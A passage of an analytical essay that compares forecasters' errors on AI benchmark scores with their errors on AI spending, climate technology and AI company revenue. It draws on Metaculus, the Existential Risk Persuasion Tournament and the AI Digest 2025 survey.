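Forecasters strongly tended to underpredict benchmarks over a few months, but this tendency had disappeared for questions due about two years after the forecasts. Leaving out the three edge-of-range questions changes the means to 77%, 73% and 58%, which weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. Prieto found that accuracy did not depend on how far ahead the forecasts were, but the direction of the errors apparently did, plausibly because short-range forecasts stayed near the current record while longer-range ones allowed for a trend.

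The economic lean comes entirely from the last three questions. The seven that came due by January 2022 have a mean of 50%.

These groups are small, and a pattern found by sorting the data afterwards deserves less trust than one predicted in advance. Still, the pattern weakens the case for applying this crowd's record on benchmarks to economic transformation. People who infer that AI will transform the economy sooner than expected are usually thinking years ahead, and this crowd did not clearly underpredict even the benchmarks at the longest horizon with results.

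### Whether the benchmark lean would continue

The tournament's rounds cannot serve as repeat tests because they overlap. Forecasting on the three COCO questions closed in February, March and April 2021, before the first of them had resolved.

In August 2023, Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, asked Prieto how likely it was that the benchmark lean was a real, lasting bias and not a statistical accident, and what probability Prieto would give to underprediction on a similar number of new benchmark questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but did not assume that the underestimation would continue. AI progress might slow down, though Prieto would not bet on it, or forecasters might already have become more bullish, which Prieto thought had happened to some extent. Prieto considered the evidence of bias in the other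 categories much weaker, because they had fewer questions and some of the misses had special causes.

A week later Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on the mean outcome percentile of the site's forecasts on AI benchmark questions. Mühlbacher suggested that forecasters might end up too high by "overreacting" to Prieto's post. Publishing a bias can change it, which is one more reason not to add a fixed correction to later forecasts. The question covers only benchmarks, so its answer cannot settle whether economic forecasts need correcting.

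The two also disagreed about how good the forecasts were. Prieto used a logarithmic score. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and each doubling of the probability density at the true value adds one point. The tournament's average was 0.70, so a typical forecast gave the true value about 1.6 times the density of an even spread. The average for all of the site's numerical questions was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. Prieto suggested that the AI questions might be harder, or that they had attracted less careful forecasting despite the prizes.

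Mühlbacher replied that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before resolving, which is unusual on Metaculus. He also objected to reading much into only about 70% of the forecasts beating an even spread. Someone who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because the other third of rolls give sums that are less likely than an even spread implies. If poor engagement did contribute, though, it could help explain the benchmark errors, since inattentive forecasters are more likely to leave an old record as their prediction.

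In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of AI questions on the site, 34 of which had resolved by the time of Prieto's analysis. Prieto found no overall bias in their forecasts. This is weak evidence against a lean on benchmarks, because the later tournament also showed no overall bias until Prieto separated the questions by category, and the earlier series was too small to separate this way.

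Dillon's 2021 analysis suggested that forecasters leaned slightly towards overprediction on yes-or-no questions, since fewer developments had occurred than the median forecasts implied. The result depends on which forecasts are used, because Dillon estimated a 2.5% chance of seeing so few developments if the median forecasts were right, but a 25% chance under the lower-quartile forecasts.

Dillon also examined 16 numerical questions and found that forecasts were too high on eight and too low on eight. The forecasters were much too confident, since only two of the 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have fallen. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its record on AI and reported that too few further questions had resolved to tell whether Dillon's conclusions still held.

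Dillon's results and Prieto's can both be right. A yes-or-no question is often about a particular achievement that someone has to attempt and announce before a deadline, while the best score on a popular test rises whenever anyone beats it. A crowd might overestimate how often such achievements will happen and underestimate how far the best scores will rise. The direction of error would then depend on the form of the question, even among questions about what AI can do.

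Some of the tournament's longer-range economic questions cover years of large AI revenues. One is about Alphabet's market value on 14 December 2026. When forecasting closed in February 2025, the median was $3.02 trillion in 2020 dollars, according to Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be* (2020). Another is about the share of US GDP that software and information services will contribute in the last quarter of 2030. The estimate in Metaculus' *What percent will software and information services contribute to US GDP* is 6.13%, almost twice the share in late 2022. Forecasters already expected a large rise, so the sector could grow quickly and still fall short of their prediction.

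## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: the same people on AI, spending and climate technology

The Metaculus tournament covered only AI and the technology sector, so its results cannot show how its forecasters would have done on other technologies. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), one pool of people forecast AI benchmarks, the cost of building AI systems and the progress of climate technology. By mid-2025, enough of those questions had resolved to compare the errors.

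### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts specialised in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk generally. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Institute, explains that the analysis separated experts in a question's own field from the other experts.

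The tournament had four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, and later debated in mixed groups and revised their forecasts again.

The Forecasting Research Institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. It also experimented with bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Participants therefore had a financial reason to take the near-term questions seriously.

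Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. But members of a team read the same arguments, so a mistaken argument could push many forecasts in the same direction.

The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, citing the full report, noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes a strong interest in risks from AI, and AI specialists outside it might have made different forecasts.

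### Four surprises about AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an analysis of the 38 questions that had resolved. It counts 172 questions in the whole tournament. *The Returns to Science* counts 59, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Three of the resolved questions were about tests of language models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported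 by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups underpredicted AI progress on all four questions, and superforecasters did so by more. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was nearly right. They gave the outcome 43.5%, and an outcome exactly at the median would have received 50%.

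If these figures are probabilities of a result at least as good as the one observed, which is the natural reading for a test score, they can be converted into outcome percentiles. The average across the three tests is then about 88% for superforecasters and 70% for domain experts, compared with 63% for the Metaculus benchmark forecasts. The Metaculus tendency to underpredict had disappeared on questions due about two years ahead, but a longer horizon evidently doesn't prevent underprediction, since superforecasters gave Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance within almost three years.

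The three test results could still have a common cause. Participants made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and better language models would raise scores on all three tests. If the tests were independent, well-calibrated superforecasters would see three results this high about 0.1% of the time (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201). If the tests always moved together, the chance would be as high as 7.2%, the smallest of the three probabilities. For domain experts, the range is 2.3% to 21.4%. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' errors more easily than the superforecasters' errors.

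### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants also made forecasts about two climate technologies, green hydrogen (a fuel made by splitting water with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere). The median forecasts for 2024 were far too optimistic for both.

| Question | Superforecaster median | Domain expert median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
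| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both superforecasters and experts overpredicted progress on hydrogen and air capture. For hydrogen, a lower price means more progress. Superforecasters predicted a price 40% below the actual one, and experts predicted one 53% below. Superforecasters also expected 32 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was, and experts expected 60 times as much.

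The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, which is evidence against a general tendency to underpredict technology. They could still have a slight tendency of that kind, outweighed in the climate forecasts by a stronger optimism about climate technology. But using their AI errors to correct their climate forecasts would have made those forecasts worse.

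Domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. As with Group B in the earlier invented example, the forecasters' order, from most to least optimistic, was the same on both subjects, but the direction of their errors changed.

The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the results do not show that the people who were optimistic about AI were also optimistic about hydrogen. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, or the tournament may have attracted enthusiasts from both fields.

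The 80 superforecasters formed one pool, but not all of them answered every question. According to Hadshar, only 31 or 32 answered each of three questions about the costs and efficiency of AI computing. The group medians for AI and for climate may therefore come from partly different people.

There were only two climate questions, so the overprediction could also come from one shock, such as weaker investment in clean energy than participants expected. But lowering the price of hydrogen or capturing a lot of carbon dioxide requires companies to finance and build plants, whereas a high test score requires only one good AI system. AI's effects on GDP similarly depend on how fast firms invest and reorganise, so the same optimism could make forecasts of those effects too high.

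### The cost of the largest training run

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much money would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. This economic question concerns the cost of making AI, not the value of what AI produces.

For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $35 million and the median expert about $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The expert figure combines all types of expert because only five to seven AI specialists answered the questions on investment and efficiency, out of 14 to 19 experts in total.

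Developers rarely disclose what a training run costs, so the outcome is an estimate. The best candidate for the largest run of 2024 with a detailed estimate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range (the square root of the product of its two ends) gives

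63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

That is about 11 times the superforecasters' median and 6.5 times the experts'. The ranges are wide. Multiplying their low ends together gives $130 million, and multiplying their high ends gives $1.2 billion. Even the low figure is more than twice the experts' median, and because each low end is a 10th percentile, all three true values are very unlikely to fall below them.

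A separate calculation supports this order of magnitude. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, including GPT-4.5 and several smaller models. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion more on other research and development computing, such as trial runs and synthetic data. If "experiment" meant the whole process of developing a model, the forecasts would be even further below the outcome.

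The accounting method changes the estimated cost of training a model, but not by enough to make the forecasts accurate. Hadshar cites an estimate by Cottier of $43 million for GPT-4. A Stanford University estimate based on cloud rental prices, reproduced by the chart-publishing site Voronoi, is $78 million, less than twice as much. Stanford's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, also reproduced by Voronoi, is $191 million.

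#### Why the forecasts were low

According to the teams' written explanations, many forecasters multiplied the cost of a recent model by a modest factor. One team thought that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years. Forecasters who gave higher figures typically started from what a large company could afford or from the cost of past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would quickly rise towards that level.

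Several teams considered a rapid upward trend and rejected it. One calculated that an older trend in computing use would imply a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. The team was right that this could not happen, but spending could grow more slowly and still far exceed the forecasts. In work published after the tournament, Cottier estimated that the cost of final training runs rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) a year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, $10 million would grow to about $96 million in two years, and $43 million to about $410 million.

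Forecasters also gave more specific reasons to expect low spending. Technology companies were cutting costs in 2022, and cheaper chips and better algorithms might let developers build stronger models without spending more. Research by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested that a shortage of text would limit the size of language models, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's model from that research. Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been "showing off" with expensive models and would soon stop.

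The $35 million forecast for 2024 was probably already too low when participants made it, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Hadshar notes that unreleased models counted under the question's rules, but that participants did not raise the possibility of such models in their explanations. They may have overlooked it or misunderstood the rules.

A rough calculation splits the error into two parts, the starting value and the expected growth. Suppose a superforecaster believed that the largest training run so far had cost $10 million and expected a rise to $35 million, a factor of 3.5. If GPT-4 actually cost $43 million and GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, the cost really grew by a factor of about 9. The forecaster's starting value was then too low by a factor of 4.3 and the expected growth by a factor of 2.6, which multiply to give the total error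 of a factor of 11. Measured in logarithms, more than half of that error came from not knowing what developers were already spending. That gap in knowledge would affect forecasts of AI spending, but it gives little reason to expect the same people to underestimate GDP growth.

The forecasts for later years are harder to excuse. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 was about $300 million, which, together with their median for 2024, implies that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. Comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* give a median forecast of about $100 million for 2030 and a high-end forecast of $250 million. Grok 4's estimated cost exceeded both more than five years early.

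The 2030 forecast was too low, but counting such errors before the deadline exaggerates underprediction, much as early resolutions do. The largest amount spent on a training run can only rise, so by 2025 it was possible to show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high.

In the same comments, readers disagreed about how serious the mistake was. One defended the participants because they had made their forecasts before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before much information about GPT-4 was available. Another replied that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing, and that GPT-3 had then convinced many people that larger models were worth paying for. The information needed for a higher forecast existed, even if the exact cost of GPT-4 was secret.

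One well-known forecast from the same period was too high. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. In August 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra thought this somewhat less likely. The original forecast was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, which made it much more accurate than the tournament's medians. Underprediction was therefore not inevitable given the information available at the time.

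#### The price of computing

The tournament also asked participants to forecast the lowest price of a given amount of computing power on a widely used processor by the end of 2024. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median forecast to 7 × 10^17 calculations per dollar. An Epoch estimate available in 2023 was 4.2 × 10^18, six times as many, so the superforecasters underpredicted progress. Epoch's estimate was also outside the participants' 90% range.

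Errors about the future don't explain all of this gap either. Some participants based their forecasts on outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive than it already was. They were also forecasting the retail price of a chip, whereas large companies pay less. On the Metaculus questions, Prieto found that forecasters had overpredicted computing power, so the direction of error on the inputs to AI differed between the two tournaments, although they measured different things.

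At least three of the tournament's questions about 2024 concerned money: the price of hydrogen, the price of computing and the cost of the largest training run. Participants were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen, too pessimistic about how far the price of computing would fall, and underpredicted the cost of the largest training run. The errors on the two AI questions were in the same direction as those on the benchmarks. This is some evidence that underpredicting test scores goes with underpredicting AI investment, which is plausible because developers spend more on training to get better models.

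Spending on AI training runs is weak evidence about the rest of the economy. A $390 million training run would greatly surprise someone who expected $35 million, but it is about 0.0013% of annual US GDP. High spending also shows only that developers expected a return, and they could be wrong.

### Overall accuracy and beliefs about risk

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the two main groups had opposite results on AI and climate technology.

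According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who predicts little change will do well on such questions and badly on AI benchmarks, even without a particular bias against AI. Most economy-wide statistics also change slowly, so the same approach could produce good GDP forecasts in ordinary times. It would fail if AI caused growth to move far from its trend, but the errors on MATH and MMLU don't show whether that will happen.

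The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would help identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

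One reason may be that participants who disagreed about the distant future mostly agreed about the near future. According to the full report, as quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, those most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. If forecasts are nearly the same, the outcomes can't show much about whose view of 2100 is better.

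The accuracy score also combines questions on which optimism about technology helped with questions on which it hurt. Someone who expected rapid progress everywhere would score better on the AI benchmarks and worse on hydrogen and air capture. Their overall score could be average even if their AI forecasts were unusually accurate. A near-zero correlation between overall accuracy and beliefs about AI risk is therefore compatible with a real relationship between those beliefs and errors on AI benchmarks. Testing for that relationship would require signed errors on the AI questions alone.

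In the risk forecasts, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that a person's general outlook can influence forecasts on quite different subjects. But these questions extend to 2100, so the correlation does not show whose outlook is mistaken. A tendency to expect disasters is also not the same as a tendency to expect rapid economic growth.

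Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill the Institute calls intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of every risk. This skill is not a substitute for knowing outcomes, because the forecasts being predicted can be wrong. On AI benchmarks, most superforecasters gave numbers that turned out to be too low.

### The economic questions that resolve in 2030

The tournament's questions about the wider economy will not resolve until 2030. They cover the share of US GDP from software and information services, labour force participation in OECD countries, and US spending on computer research and development. Until then, the tournament cannot show whether errors on the benchmark questions predict errors on these economic questions.

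Of the three, only labour force participation is an economy-wide outcome. But the Institute could already run a ranking test by comparing each participant's benchmark forecasts with their forecasts for all three. A strong correlation would be the first sign in this tournament that individuals bring the same lean to both kinds of question.

A survey at the end of the tournament asked more directly about economic transformation. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of the highest level in any earlier year. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the median expert 16%. The median estimates for the same rise in GDP by 2100 were lower, at 3% and 10%, even though the later deadline includes every year up to 2070.

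If the same people answered both questions consistently, the probability for 2100 could not be lower. The medians could be in the wrong order if different people skipped each question, but Hadshar treats them as a sign of inconsistent views. In the main tournament, the experts' median for 2100 was 19%, almost double their answer in the survey. Wording and context alone evidently moved these forecasts by several percentage points, so it isn't clear which figure to correct for benchmark errors.

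## The AI Digest surveys: benchmarks nearly right, revenue too low

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked one group of people to forecast both benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025. Both kinds of question covered the same twelve months and have resolved, so the forecasters' errors on them are easier to compare than those in the earlier tournaments.

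The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Most heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they do not represent AI professionals in general. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

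### Forecasts and outcomes for 2025

The survey had five benchmark questions. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld uses simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

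AI Digest also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On public concern, it asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
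| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high, and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points below the outcome. Revenue was nearly double the forecast.

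The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, however, because it fell between two groups that had erred in opposite directions. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to Eli Lifland. Epoch AI puts the median of the early forecasts about 30 points below the eventual outcome and the median of the later ones about 10 points above it, or roughly 11% and 51%. The announcement apparently shifted forecasts from too low to too high.

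For Cybench, AI Digest showed respondents an outdated best score of 35%. It did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Epoch AI found from the written explanations that many respondents had not extrapolated the trend. Many also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. This last mistake was about companies' behaviour and has no obvious bearing on what AI systems can do.

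Respondents had the opposite expectation for SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that developers were working hard to raise their scores, and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly correct. It finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model in its own runs.

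OSWorld is the hardest of the five to interpret. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from substantially different tests. The recorded outcome also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published its analysis, so a forecast that had been fairly close became a clearer underprediction.

### How much larger the revenue miss was

The table below compares forecasts of revenue and test scores by the share of the actual change that the median forecaster predicted. It gives this share on the usual linear scale and on a logarithmic one, ln(forecast ÷ start) ÷ ln(outcome ÷ start), which compares growth factors.

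The revenue figures also need a correction, because the $4.7 billion starting value included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, about four months before the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that by year-end OpenAI had reached $5.5 billion and Anthropic $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. If forecasters would have said $16 billion whatever the starting value, they predicted even less growth than it seemed. But if they reached $16 billion by multiplying the starting value by 3.4, they would have answered about $21.8 billion had AI Digest given them $6.4 billion.

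| Question | Share of change predicted, linear | Share of change predicted, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 127% | 122% |
| Cybench | 57% | 67% |
| OSWorld | 74% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 98% | 99% |
| *Average of the five benchmarks* | *90%* | *93%* |
| Revenue, original start | 44% | 66% |
| Revenue, corrected start, same forecast | 40% | 59% |
| Revenue, corrected start, same growth factor | 64% | 79% |

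The logarithmic figures for revenue can be read as fractions of the year. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion, it passed the $16 billion forecast for December in early August, 59% of the way through the year and about five months early.

With the original revenue baseline, revenue was clearly a larger miss than Cybench on the linear scale, but the two were nearly equal on the logarithmic scale. If forecasters would have kept their growth factor, correcting that baseline makes Cybench the larger miss on both scales. But Cybench's baseline was also wrong. If forecasters had started from 45% and added the same 27 points, they would have predicted 73% of the change on the linear scale, compared with 64% for revenue, making revenue the larger miss. On the logarithmic scale, the two would be nearly equal, at 78% for Cybench and 79% for revenue.

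The Cybench and revenue errors are about the same size if we count failures on the benchmark instead of successes. The Cybench forecast of 62% implied that AI systems would fail 38% of the tasks, and they failed 18%, so the implied failure rate was too high by a factor of 2.1. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9.

A safer claim is that respondents did worse on revenue than on the average benchmark, because this holds in every row of the table. The respondents' uncertainty ranges also support this claim. About a third of those who answered the revenue question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Only 58% of these ranges contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 77% to 87% for the other benchmarks. The revenue ranges that missed all missed the same outcome, so the low figure could still reflect a single surprise.

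Small groups on Metaculus, of between 8 and 15 people per question, answered the same questions. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, their forecasts were too high for RE-Bench (1.25) and FrontierMath (65.7%) but too low for revenue ($16.3 billion, about the same as the AI Digest median). A later Metaculus estimate of revenue, from 13 forecasters, was $29.9 billion. Forecasters had underestimated revenue a year ahead but corrected the error by the time the question resolved.

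In the AI Digest survey, the average benchmark error and the revenue error had the same sign, so the group technically passes the direction test. But knowing the benchmark errors would have done little to improve the revenue forecast. If someone had known in advance that the group would predict 90% of the change on benchmarks, and had scaled up its predicted revenue increase to match, the corrected forecast would have been $4.7 billion + ($11.3 billion ÷ 0.90), or about $17.2 billion. That closes only about a twelfth of the gap between the original forecast and the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

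### Whether respondents misread the revenue question

For a fast-growing company, annualised revenue in December is far above what it earned over the whole year. If revenue grows at a steady percentage rate,

revenue for the year = (end rate − start rate) ÷ ln(end rate ÷ start rate)

For a rise from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, this gives about $15.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion would have been very close as a forecast of the year's total, so many people may have answered the wrong question.

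Epoch AI doubts that confusion between annualised and full-year revenue explains much of the miss. Of 33 written explanations, nine explicitly referred to annualised revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and the other 22 were vague. Lifland pointed out that the survey's background figures were annualised, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth factor would have given an annualised answer however they read the question.

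Ajeya Cotra misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue and predicted about $17 billion. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the actual total was very close to that, but concludes that the misreading made no difference, because the forecast must have come from multiplying the annualised baseline.

The background notes contained one figure for a whole year, OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. AI Digest told respondents that this implied a higher annualised figure by December, but not how much higher. By the formula above, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have had to reach about $21 billion by December if it began the year at $5.5 billion, and more if it began lower. The median forecast for all three companies combined was below what the projection implied for OpenAI alone. Some respondents may have distrusted the projection, and others may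 have treated $11.6 billion as roughly the December figure. The second group would have made the mistake that Epoch AI discounts, even though they had an annualised baseline.

The notes also contained enough information for a better forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Another sixteen months at that rate would have brought it to $18.2 billion. Anthropic's had risen from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and continuing that trend for a year gives $6.3 billion. Adding xAI's $100 million brings the total to about $24.6 billion. This extrapolation, which accounts for the age of the OpenAI figure, would have removed about 60% of the error.

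Nearly half of the remaining error came from Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. That leaves about $21 billion for the other two companies, so OpenAI's projection of its own revenue had been fairly accurate.

### Individual forecasters

Cotra finished third on the leaderboard and was too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which Cotra had forecast about a week before o3 appeared. On revenue, Cotra was 44% too low. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes this as the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's real-world usefulness. Cotra recalled making that conventional mistake in earlier years but had not recorded it. Part of the revenue error again comes from the baseline. Cotra's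 growth factor of about 3.8, applied to a baseline of $6.4 billion, would have given roughly $24 billion.

Cotra's revenue forecast was too low, while her benchmark forecasts were too high, so lowering the revenue forecast to match her benchmark errors would have made it worse. One person's errors cannot establish a pattern, but they show that a highly ranked forecaster can err in opposite directions on the two kinds of question in the same year.

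Staff of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and helped design the survey, also did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Eli Lifland reports that, relative to other forecasters, they did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which changed less than forecast. Vollmer did worst relative to others on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case, they had expected faster progress than occurred.

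The group's published scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. So people who expect unusually rapid progress do not always underpredict it.

Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about equally accurate. Individual scores ran from around −6 to 2. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks and the second 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The groups could still have erred in opposite directions, with one forecasting too high and the other too low.

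For the same reason, places on the leaderboard cannot show whether the people with the lowest benchmark forecasts also had the lowest revenue forecasts. The closest substitute is a chart of how respondents' answers correlate with each other, which requires only the forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues report that most of the survey's indicators are positively correlated. If benchmarks and revenue follow this pattern, people who expected higher scores also tended to expect higher revenue.

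The announcement of o3 could produce such a correlation even without lasting differences between forecasters. Forecasts were generally higher after it, so people who answered in January would tend to give higher numbers on several questions than those who answered in early December. Calculating the correlation separately for forecasts made before and after the announcement would remove most of this effect. Even then, a single revenue question is such an unreliable measure of whether a person tends to forecast high or low that a weak correlation would not rule out a strong relationship.

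### Competing readings of the revenue miss

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that AI models become more impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". If he is right, it is unsurprising that the survey's respondents, most of whom expected human-level AI early, were about right on benchmark scores. Their accuracy on benchmarks would then be little evidence of how quickly AI becomes useful.

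Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel, but offers revenue as a possible counterexample. Revenue grew faster than even this unusually bullish group had predicted, which suggests that AI's usefulness was growing faster than either camp expected. Epoch AI says AI may therefore be an even bigger deal than the respondents thought.

The forecasts of public concern support Patel's side. Respondents expected concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by only about half. Some of the highest forecasts assumed that job losses would alarm the public, but those losses had not happened on the expected scale. The question is a crude measure, since 0.6% would be about six people in a sample of a thousand, and many respondents probably picked a small round number. Still, the same group underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it,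 so its errors were not a general underestimate of AI's effects.

Revenue is only weak evidence of growth in economic output. It can also jump while benchmark scores rise steadily, if a small improvement makes a product good enough for a large new group of customers. You and Bye describe two possible cases. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about threefold in 2024. They suggest coding agents crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when a product will cross such a threshold.

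### The survey on 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of December. Cotra published forecasts for several similar quantities on 14 January, after scoring the 2025 forecasts, so this round does not overlap with the previous one.

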